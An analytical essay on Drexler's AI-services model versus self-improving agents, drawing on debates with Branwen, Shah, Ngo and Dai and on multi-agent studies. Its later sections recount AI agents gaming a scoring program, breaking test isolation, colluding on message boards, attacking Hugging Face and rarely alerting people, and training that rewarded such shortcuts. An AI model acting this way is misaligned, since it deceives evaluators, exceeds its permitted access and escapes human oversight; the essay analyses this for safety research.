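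Replacing the self-improving agent with services is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a slow takeoff. In the model, an industry of services with an r of 1.2 and enough computing power for experiments would accelerate just as a single machine would, even though the word "services" suggests ordinary product cycles. Drexler did not claim otherwise, and he expected that progress through automated research could be very fast.

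The organisation of research could still affect its speed indirectly. Services that had to wait for a person to approve each result would do less research per day, and passing work between services might lose information that a single system would keep. These effects would lower R or r in the model. Their size would have to be measured, and they could be small enough for faster software to offset.

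This weakens one reason for reassurance in Drexler's account, that capable services will arrive in time to help people control AGI agents. Services could still come first under the growth model, but the model does not establish how long the agents would take to follow. If software efficiency were doubling every month when the best services arrived, people might have only months to use them.

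## What would a self-improving agent add to an automated research pipeline?

A self-improving agent would speed up AI research only if it got more useful research out of the same chips than an automated pipeline could. Drexler argues that it wouldn't, and that nobody therefore has a strong practical reason to build one. His critics reply that a single integrated system would eventually do the work better, even if a pipeline of services came first.

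### Drexler's case that it would add nothing

Suppose someone discovers a mechanism that lets AI improve AI with hardly any human effort. Drexler points out that weaker versions would have come first, so developers would already know how to train and run such systems. They would naturally use the new mechanism on whatever research tasks they wanted done. They could also build it into an agent that worked on itself, but he sees "no compelling reason to package and seal AI development processes in an opaque box".

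In the hypothetical laboratory, engineers could give the mechanism to the architecture-search service the day it arrived and keep testing each new network as before.

A self-improving agent would need everything the pipeline has. To keep improving, it would have to propose designs, choose data, run training and work out what went wrong. Drexler argues that putting all this inside one agent hides the complexity without removing any of it. Theorists who assume an unexplained breakthrough that lets the agent do the work could just as well assume the same breakthrough in the pipeline.

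His last point, about demand, is that customers pay for results, and the pipeline could supply any result that an agent could. A laboratory that chose an agent over separate services would also give up the ability to test each service alone and have one criticise another's proposals.

The point about the mechanism holds as long as developers can separate the mechanism from the agent. If the ability to improve AI emerged only from training one network on the whole research process, developers would have no separate mechanism to use in the other services. The point about demand is also incomplete, because a pipeline that could supply the same results might still supply them later or at a higher cost.

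### Why tools might turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and displays the result, and a person decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation but then performs the action itself.

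Branwen's economic argument applies the bottleneck rule to the person overseeing a program, whose oversight might account for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

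He also argues that agency makes an AI system more intelligent, even at tasks that only require an answer. The system's actions can include choosing which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which network design to try, and it can learn to make these choices well.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she fixes her list of learning rates in advance, she needs about a thousand training runs. If she chooses each one after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten runs. In general, finding the limit to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε runs with a fixed list and about log₂(1/ε) with repeated halving.

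This is a strong argument against tools that only answer questions, but it is much weaker against services. A service may take as many actions as its task requires, and a search that ends after ten training runs is clearly bounded. Branwen lists Zoph and Le's architecture search among his examples of agency making AI better, while Drexler cites it as an example of automated research that needs no AGI agent. Both descriptions are fair, because Branwen and Drexler use "agent" in different senses. In a later note, Branwen describes Drexler's report as a prediction that narrow tools will win out economically. That is only roughly right, since Drexler's services can be broad and can act.

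Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no actions. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

When training budgets are limited, the result depends mostly on those conditions. Real teams of AI agents often do worse than one agent, as the experiments below show, yet the same reasoning would prove that they never can, because the members could ignore each other.

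Language models are some evidence against Branwen's argument about intelligence, because they acquired most of their broad knowledge from text that people had already collected and that the models did not select. The later stage of training, which rewards models for solving problems, is closer to what Branwen expected.

### Does one integrated system beat many parts?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, objected on different grounds. He thought that for any particular task, a well-integrated system would outperform a modular collection of services once developers had enough data, computing power and model capacity. His main evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task instead of building it from separately designed parts. End-to-end training had already outperformed modular designs in computer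 vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

Shah accepted that services would come first, since a structured approach works with less data and computing power. He also agreed that a modular system would handle unfamiliar conditions better. Two years later he added that harder tasks need more resources before an integrated system outperforms a structured one. On this view, people at any given time use structured systems for the hardest tasks, and integrated ones gradually replace them as resources grow.

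Drexler asked what end-to-end training would mean for a system that drives cars, holds conversations and does AI research, since each task has its own inputs and its own measure of success. Training parts of a system separately can also make it more robust. Driving data contains few examples of children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a car could benefit from a model of children's behaviour trained elsewhere.

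In correspondence with Shah, Drexler added that direct links between skills are probably sparse. For example, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are of little use in organic synthesis. He thought this sparsity came from the structure of the tasks. Shah suspected it came from the limits of human minds, but said he didn't know how to argue for that.

Drexler's argument from sparse links between subjects is weakest for the AI research pipeline, where he most needs it. His examples are persuasive, but the tasks of AI research are much more closely related than the subjects he draws on. The best data for a network depends on its architecture, and the best architecture depends on the chips that will run it.

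Another of his replies was that services can be integrated too. They can exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, and developers can jointly train services that often work together. In the report he describes components as "distinct, yet deeply integrated". Shah answered that the more developers integrate the services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has or whether it is misbehaving. A pipeline might match the integrated system this way, but it would lose some of the transparency that made it attractive.

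An integrated system need not be an agent. Shah thought that an opaque, well-integrated system might still specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans. He could therefore be right about performance even if the older picture of a self-improving agent is wrong.

Language models later settled part of the dispute in Shah's favour, which is why Drexler made his partial concession about complexity in 2023. He also wrote then that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable system of task-focused ones. The success of language models is consistent with his position, because it shows that one network can usefully contain many skills but does not show that the network should run its own development.

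Ngo's main objection in *Comments on CAIS* was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay.

He argued that people aren't clever enough to specify the best parts for a system, or even to follow what passes between them, so a pipeline that had to be comprehensible would lose to one that learned its own structure. The better system could still have parts, but calling them services wouldn't make it safer, just as calling each lobe of the human brain a service wouldn't make the brain safer.

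A general language model can now handle the essay example by both reading the sources and writing the post. But using such a model raises a dilemma that Ngo had already described. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Laboratories have mostly chosen powerful services.

### One agent against several

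*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has since measured what is lost when a task is divided among agents. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The other kinds had an orchestrator, discussion among the agents, or both. All the designs had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone.

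| Benchmark | Success rate of single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team had an average effect of −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied greatly by task. In the Minecraft test, a single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. When an orchestrator divided the task among a team, it had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

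Financial analysis suited teams much better. The single agent looked at one source after another and didn't cover enough of them. In the team, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third considered the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, but this is a loose tendency at best. The best team still did better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and most teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34 per cent of the time. The smallest differences also mean little, because each of eight models attempted only 20 software repairs per design. The best team's 2 per cent loss on those repairs amounts to about two tasks in 160.

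AI research includes both kinds of work. Tracing a fault in a training run is like the Minecraft test because each check depends on the last, while trying five unrelated ideas for a new architecture is more like the financial analysis.

Teams have done less well in later comparisons. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) used questions that require several connected steps of reasoning, and found that single agents matched or beat teams when both could produce the same amount of reasoning. The theoretical explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender read, so an agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads gains nothing from another agent's summary. Real models sometimes use long inputs badly, and Tran and Kiela expected teams to become competitive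 when that happens or when teams can use more computing power.

Many published successes also depended on an unfair comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of teams. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a model that answered once, the advantage disappeared when the single model could produce several answers and combine them, usually by majority vote. Against baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

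In one of the audited studies, for example, a model that answered once was right 67.0 per cent of the time. Five copies that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time, and a simple vote on the answers they gave before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate took more computing power than the vote and gave a worse result.

Debates use more than they appear to. If K agents talk for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the cost is equal to that of

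KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers, so a fair test would compare it with a vote of 20.

Agents have more to gain from communicating when they know different things, but that alone isn't enough. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents that each saw part of the evidence debated a question with four possible answers and scored worse than random guessing.

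These studies are good evidence about the drawbacks of dividing a task, but only indirect evidence about Drexler's argument. The teams were mostly copies of general models exchanging messages, rather than specialised services that developers had trained to work together. The single agent wasn't an AGI agent, because it received a bounded task and stopped when it had finished. Drexler could therefore count its successes as those of a well-chosen service.

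### Which gains would require an agent?

A pipeline might be able to copy most of an AGI agent's advantages without becoming a single self-modifying system with goals of its own.

The self-improving agent's easiest advantage for a pipeline to copy is its lower coordination overhead, since a laboratory needn't divide work that one model does better alone. A model that spends two days tracing a fault, with every test result in its context, is still providing a service if someone assigned it the fault and its work ends with the fix. To decide when to use a team, an orchestrator could apply a rule like the one Kim and colleagues fitted to their data, which picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out configurations.

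Learning across the whole research process is harder for separate services to copy. An integrated agent might discover from a failure in its latest code that it had chosen the wrong data months earlier. In the invented laboratory, engineers could get a similar effect by scoring the data-curation service on how well the next code optimiser performs, or by training the two networks together. Neither change would give the curator goals outside its task. But the curator might start using labels that only the code optimiser could interpret, which would make it hard for engineers to test either service alone.

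Some research pays off only after months of experiments that look useless on their own, so an agent that could plan that far ahead would have an advantage. A pipeline could pursue a long-term aim with two bounded services, one that spends an hour writing a plan and another that carries out the next step. Ngo doubted that a service in charge of many others could stay bounded, because it would probably need arbitrarily long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. Long-term planning would be the hardest of an agent's advantages to add to a pipeline without making the pipeline nearly an agent itself.

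A long-lived agent would also remember what it had tried. Services can get much of this benefit by reading a shared record of past experiments, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that good memory software can greatly improve the performance of a model whose parameters never change. But some lessons from a failed experiment are hard to write down. An agent that updated its own parameters might keep more of these lessons, while the pipeline could not absorb them until engineers trained the next version.

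A pipeline doesn't have to be an agent to avoid delays for human approval. A laboratory could let its orchestrator start training runs and install new services overnight without approval, and the pipeline would then wait no longer than an agent would. Branwen's trading example is a reason to remove human approval from either kind of system. In both cases, the laboratory loses the checks that people provide.

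Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake services eventually because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would optimise harder for self-improvement. The first reason is the same as Shah's argument. The second is mostly a matter of priorities, since a company could also spend nearly all its chips on improving its AI.

The remaining difference is that an agent could have goals of its own, which a pipeline of services can't have by definition. Drexler is surely right that customers wouldn't pay extra for such goals. But customers might get them anyway, if the training that produced the most capable system also made it more inclined to pursue goals. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this is already happening, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Drexler expected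 the opposite, because training a system to do a bounded task efficiently discourages it from spending effort on anything else. His argument about demand can't settle this disagreement, which is about the side effects of training.

### What experiment would decide it?

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when its newest versions made the changes than when the original agent made them all. But a pipeline would also use its newest coding service to make changes, so this result isn't evidence that self-modification is better than Drexler's loop.

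A better experiment would start two research systems with the same model, chips, tools and objective, such as cutting the cost of training a model to a given standard. One would be a pipeline of services whose parameters stayed fixed while they worked. The other would be a single system that kept a lasting memory, learned from the results of the whole research process, and could change its own code and parameters. Both would run without waiting for human approval, so that neither could win just by avoiding those delays. Researchers would repeat each run several times and judge the results on tests that neither system had used.

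If the integrated system outperformed the pipeline, the researchers could give the pipeline a shared memory, then joint training, then a long-range planner. If the pipeline caught up once its services trained together, the integrated system's advantage would have come from joint training, which Drexler could adopt. If the pipeline still lagged after all three additions, that would be strong evidence against his claim that agents add nothing.

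Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for comparing teams with single agents also applies to the budgets here. Researchers must give the pipeline at least as much of every resource they have chosen to match if they want to show that the integrated system is better, and no more of any of them if they want to show that it isn't.

They would also have to repeat the comparison with larger and larger budgets, because a test at one budget couldn't distinguish Shah's view from Drexler's. Shah's view implies that the pipeline would lead at first and then fall behind, and that this would happen later for harder tasks. Drexler's view implies that the pipeline would keep up, provided its services could be integrated as closely as the work required.

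If a self-improving agent got 20 per cent more research out of the same chips at every stage, the 13 doublings that took 43 months with r = 1.2 would take about 36. That could decide a race between two companies, but it wouldn't make a slowing loop accelerate. To do that, the agent would have to raise r by finding ideas that the pipeline would miss no matter how long it ran.

Nobody should run this experiment with a powerful system that is free to choose its own goals. A responsible laboratory would give the integrated system a bounded objective, a secure environment and a fixed end date. Drexler could then reasonably call the system a service, but the laboratory would still learn whether integration was worthwhile.

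## Could the pipeline as a whole behave as an agent with goals?

By definition, an individual service has no goals of its own. But a pipeline of many services could still push towards a result nobody ordered, much as a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards.

### How to tell whether a system has a goal

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change. A clockwork toy crosses a table only if nothing is in its way, while a dog crossing a room to its food will walk around a chair. This definition doesn't require the system to have feelings or even to represent the goal anywhere, so it can apply to a whole pipeline.

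Suppose a pipeline keeps acquiring chips. If it stops when the company rejects a purchase order, it was probably following a standing instruction to buy. If it responds to the rejection by renting chips, and then cancels other teams' jobs to free up more when the rental budget runs out, people have good reason to describe it as trying to get chips.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a related idea into a number. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict what it does. The method starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each average utility that a system could achieve, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. These model behaviours range from expert to hopeless, so a clumsy system can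 also count as goal-directed. For a single repeated choice, the score is

G = the largest average of log₂(n·m(a)) that any model behaviour m achieves

Here n is the number of available actions, and m(a) is the probability that m assigns to the action a that the system took. G measures, in bits, how much better the best model predicts the system than a blind guess does.

Suppose an orchestrator chooses one of four projects each week, and one of the four would bring in more chips. The candidate goal gives that project a utility of 1 and the others 0. If the orchestrator spreads its remaining choices evenly, the scores are:

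| How often it picks the project that brings chips | G (bits) |
|---|---|
| 25% (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 70% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 2 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

The last row looks odd, but an orchestrator that always avoids chips is also somewhat predictable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that one could argue for a negative score here. The test is informative only if the project that brings chips changes from week to week. Otherwise, an orchestrator that always took the first project alphabetically could get full marks by luck.

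*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the measurements only reflect how well a formal model fits a system. Measures based on behaviour can give strange results or be impossible to compute, and researchers who look inside the system must still decide what counts as a goal. The paper suggests simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting agents.

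This warning is fair for pipelines, because whether a pipeline has goals depends on where one draws its boundary and which goals one thinks to test. It matters less to the people running one. If assuming that their pipeline is trying to acquire chips lets them predict what it will do next, they should plan for that behavior, whether or not the pipeline objectively has that goal.

### Why rational services need not add up to one rational agent

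People discussing AI safety have often assumed that a system made of rational agents will act as a single agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak".

The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, if a successful training run has a utility of 10 and a failed one 0, a run with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected utility of 6. The agent should prefer that run to a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 5.

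Drexler points out that an agent can meet these conditions without being ambitious. An agent that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no opportunity to contradict itself. An excellent translation system can't violate them either, however much it knows.

He adds that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents. Suppose the three services in the invented laboratory vote on which project should get some spare chips:

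| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimiser | Faster code | Cleaner data | New architecture |
| Architecture search | New architecture | Faster code | Cleaner data |
| Data curator | Cleaner data | New architecture | Faster code |

A group of services can have inconsistent preferences even when each service's own preferences are consistent. Suppose a majority prefers faster code to cleaner data, a majority prefers cleaner data to a new architecture, and a majority prefers a new architecture to faster code. No utility function can rank the projects that way, so the group isn't maximising one.

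Drexler also thinks that treating the group as one agent hides a useful option, which is that a client can ask one service to criticise another's proposal. This would be pointless if the two services were a single entity.

His argument is correct, but a group that fails badly as a utility maximiser can still steer strongly towards whatever its members all find useful. The same three services would all vote for more chips, because more chips would help every project. Even if they never agreed on how to use the chips, they could still acquire more every month, finding a new supplier whenever an old one ran out.

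Drexler regards the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour in composite systems as "a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, which would at least give researchers experience in dealing with them. He also calls for further study of the conditions under which a system of services would avoid agent-like behaviour.

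He later argues that goals useful for achieving many other goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, arise naturally in systems of services as "tropisms". Biologists use this term for tendencies like a plant's growth towards light. Such goals can also arise because somebody requests them, as when a laboratory asks a service to buy chips. He insists that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a will.

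That distinction matters because a plant that bends towards a window won't try to stop anyone from drawing the curtain. But the distinction depends on foresight, which some parts of a research pipeline need in order to work.

### An orchestrator that plans for months

The orchestrator is the most obvious of these parts. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepted that training could keep many services myopic by rewarding them only for the task at hand. He made an exception for a service that oversees the others, because it would need long training episodes.

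The length of an episode determines which habits training can reward. If an orchestrator's episodes last a day, training won't reward it for securing chips that it will only need next month. If they last three months, the episodes in which it secured chips early will tend to produce more research, and training will strengthen that habit even if nobody intended it.

An orchestrator with a goal would also have the means to pursue it. Drexler's model assumes that some combination of services can do almost any task. Ngo pointed out that an orchestrator able to find the right combination for its clients could also find one that serves its own goal.

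He guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built from bounded services, in which case their main disagreement would be about whether such an overseer could compete. Even if it could, dividing the overseer into services might not remove its overall direction. If one service wrote a three-month plan and others carried out the steps, each would stop after finishing its job, but the plan would remain to guide the next day's work.

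### The score that selects each generation

The score that decides which models are kept could also push a pipeline consistently in one direction, even if no part of the pipeline made long plans. Suppose 1 per cent of a laboratory's candidate models look for shortcuts around a task, and that these models pass the selection test 60 per cent of the time, while the others pass 50 per cent of the time. If each generation resembles the candidates that passed the last test, the ratio of shortcut-seeking models to the rest grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Shortcut-seeking models then make up 28 per cent of candidates after 20 generations and 71 per cent after 30.

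If engineers notice one shortcut and block it, selection favours the shortcuts that remain. The pipeline therefore keeps producing high scores by improper means as circumstances change. This makes it goal-directed by the definition above, even though no person chose the goal and no model needs to represent it.

Drexler expected efficient training to confine a service to its task, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a busload of passengers. This depends on objectives that are limited in space, time and scope, and on scores that penalize resource use and side effects.

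He considers these conditions natural for AI services. They seem less natural for a general model that has to do every job in a laboratory, since almost every ability is relevant to at least one of those jobs. The penalty for side effects is also the hardest part of a score to write, because someone has to think of them first.

### A company that removes its people

Ngo described another way the pipeline could become goal-directed, in which AI systems take over a company's management. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out. Ngo expected the narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

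Drexler argues elsewhere in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He may be right about the largest decisions but underestimate the incentive to hand over smaller ones. In a research laboratory, people might approve training runs, the installation of new services, and purchases of chips. They can easily see how much time each approval takes, but rarely see the mistakes it prevents. If the laboratory dropped all three approvals, one by one, it would have a pipeline that ran its own experiments, replaced its own parts and bought its own hardware to raise a benchmark score, even though nobody had decided to build such a system.

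People also impose limits that no score measures. An engineer might refuse to release a model because something about its answers bothered her, even if it had passed every test. A company is already a composite system that pursues profit with some determination, and its employees' other loyalties partly restrain it.

### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with some safeguards off to measure its models' hacking abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

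About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had assigned them the attack or any other joint project. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the others were copies of Sol.

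The agents' joint aim came from the test. OpenAI reports in its technical account that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these were impossible by accident. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scoring program, so the same trick could help agents with different tasks, just as more chips could help all three services.

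Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have passed. But after reading a paper about the test, they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI wasn't running, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that founded the main message board passed its notes to another, which had the same task and a larger budget. The successor began assigning work to others, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents introduced rules for pausing and vetoing each other's actions. Some pressed agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but inform everyone else.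 Several agreed, and their runs broke down or ended early.

During those few days, the group fit the definition of a goal-directed system fairly well. It tried several ways of fooling the scoring program at once and shifted effort to new ones that looked promising. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. The group also kept pursuing its aim after individual agents' runs ended, because those agents left their findings to others.

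It was still far from a single rational agent. Agents ignored each other's requests to wait, and at least one complained that somebody had overwritten its work. One agent had proposed an experiment for the common good, then cancelled its own version after estimating that the risk to its task was too high. The incident therefore does not refute Drexler's argument about composite systems, but the attack happened anyway, which illustrates how little protection that argument offers.

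The incident is harder to reconcile with what Drexler wrote about collusion. He thought developers could cleanly prevent services from colluding, because fixed functions "cannot negotiate or adapt their behavior" to suit another agent. A language model with fixed parameters can do both if it can read messages from other agents and act on them. To get the protection he described, developers would have to control both a service's parameters and what it reads.

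Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense, and suggested that the agents shared context because their models and tasks were similar. A pipeline that uses one model in every role would have this advantage too.

Ngo worried about an overseer that developers had trained for long-term planning. At OpenAI, agents assigned narrow cybersecurity tasks made themselves overseers. Training the official orchestrator carefully would not have prevented this, since any capable agent with enough time and somewhere to write could take the role.

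The group depended heavily on these coordinators. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of all eleven agents METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR couldn't determine why. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The tendency to form such groups was more durable. OpenAI had shut down an earlier message board on 5 July after agents caused an outage. Three days later, new agents built another by a different method. They had no memory of the first board, but the research model had gone through training while that board was in use.

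Its training provides the best evidence in this case that selecting by score is dangerous. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that some had rewarded this sort of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Agents also tried to probe off-limits systems more often over part of one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging began with legitimate teamwork training, where messages to other agents helped.

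Some agents hesitated. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But many noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

OpenAI describes the case as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary tests, it found that models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the conditions were unusual. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent used the message board.

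The incident shows that agents with separate, bounded tasks can form a group that works towards a shared aim, even if nobody designs an orchestrator for them. We can't tell from it how often this would happen in ordinary research. Improvised message boards had appeared in OpenAI's training since May, and METR mentions reports of them among other companies' agents, so the messaging, at least, was not an isolated accident. METR didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

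METR's account of the agents' motives is also less certain than its figures make it appear. METR had to rely on AI systems to read most of the records, and the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this analysis found that 97 were looking for access to the scoring program or information about it, and 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

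If they are roughly right, the group's members were mostly trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and the group had not acquired a goal unrelated to its work. The members would have had no further use for the scoring program once they had passed. In a research pipeline, the corresponding aim would be a high score on whatever test selects the next model, and each new model would face that test again.

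## How cheaply could the pipeline be used to build an autonomous general agent?

By 2026, anyone with access to a capable general model could turn it into a simple autonomous agent for little more than the cost of running it. The expensive parts were the model and its training on long tasks, and AI companies had already paid for both in order to sell services.

How easily the pipeline could be used to build an agent matters because we can learn little about whether AI is safe from an explanation of how it becomes capable. A laboratory might reach superintelligence without ever building an agent that pursues goals of its own. But if one of its customers could then build such an agent in an afternoon, the laboratory's restraint would have protected the world only briefly.

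### What Drexler conceded

Drexler acknowledges that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to AGI, and his model includes the service of "building unaligned AGI agents". He expects someone to build such agents "unless actively prevented", and warns that they could threaten humanity's existence if nobody directs or constrains them properly.

He expects people to build autonomous general agents mainly out of curiosity and long-standing ambition. But he also mentions people who might build one to make as much money as possible, and says this presents "particularly difficult problems". This also weakens his argument about demand, because a company that knows what it wants can buy services, but someone who wants to get rich and has no idea how might prefer an agent that works it out. Even if nearly every buyer preferred services, a single builder could still create a dangerous agent.

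Drexler also describes how a laboratory on the verge of building an untrustworthy self-improving agent could avoid doing so. It could return to saved copies of earlier versions and make them compete to produce the smallest program from which good services could be trained. A program selected for its small size would have no room for geography, history or dangerous plans. The idea is ingenious, but every laboratory in this position would have to adopt it, because a single builder could still create such an agent.

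Drexler's main answer is to prepare before AGI agents arrive. He expects superintelligent services to come first, leaving time for "unopposed preparation". People would use the services to simulate contests between attackers and defenders, biased in the attackers' favour. They would then install the defences that had won comfortably and monitor what untrustworthy groups were physically able to do. He stresses that superintelligence gives an agent power over others only if the others lack it. In a well-prepared world, a hostile agent would face security services at least as capable as itself.

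This plan works only if the interval between services and agents is longer than the preparation takes. Drexler doesn't estimate either.

### Could someone just connect two services?

In a 2019 online discussion under Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why there would be an interval between services and agents. Why wouldn't someone connect a few services to make an agent, or use services to design one, as soon as they could? Dai found arguments that services could come first, but hardly any that agents would come much later. He added that the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared would be a strong motive to hurry.

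Shah tried to reconstruct Drexler's answer, first suggesting that a hastily built agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that ordinary policing would then be enough, and Drexler wouldn't need to discuss special defences against AGI.

Shah's next, better argument was that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how anyone could use them to get very long-term planning. One could still connect a service that wrote plans to another that carried them out. Shah thought this pair would be generally intelligent but wouldn't try to preserve itself or acquire resources, because both services were bounded.

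Dai asked what would keep such aims out of the plan. A planner asked to cure cancer might produce a plan that involved human extinction and deceived anyone likely to interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but a builder in a hurry would remove the part of the planner that made its plans suitable for people and have it write plans for a machine to carry out directly.

Shah admitted he had been wrong about the two services. The plan would contain the dangerous aims, even though neither service had them. He thought this made the aims easier to deal with, because people could inspect the plan and ask the planner to interpret requests sensibly instead of literally. If such precautions were easy enough, they might become standard practice, and builders would gain little by removing them.

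Dai later asked again why someone couldn't connect a planner to an executor and give them internet access. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one goal and its aim would depend on what someone asked the planner to do. Shah acknowledged that this didn't clearly solve any major problem.

Dai was right about the timing. Shah agreed that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone, and deciding that the pair isn't an AGI agent doesn't delay it. But Shah was right that it matters where the long-term aim is, because a written plan gives people a chance to object that they wouldn't have if the aim existed only as numbers inside a network.

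Whether builders would keep that opportunity depends on how much checking slows them down. If a planner takes an hour to write a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it, skipping the check saves a seventh of the time. If the planner takes only a minute, skipping the same ten-minute check makes the process eleven times as fast. Shah's hope about standard practice is therefore reasonable when planning is slow, but much less so when it is fast. Someone also has to read the plan before the agent acts on it. METR could read the messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only after the attack.

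### Which parts of an agent are expensive?

An autonomous general agent needs a model, some software around it, and training that prepares the model for long tasks. These parts differed enormously in cost by 2026:

| Part | What it does | Cost to someone building an agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Decides what to do next | Enormous to train, but cheap to use or download |
| Control loop | Runs the model again after each step | Almost nothing |
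| Memory | Stores what the agent has tried and learned | Low |
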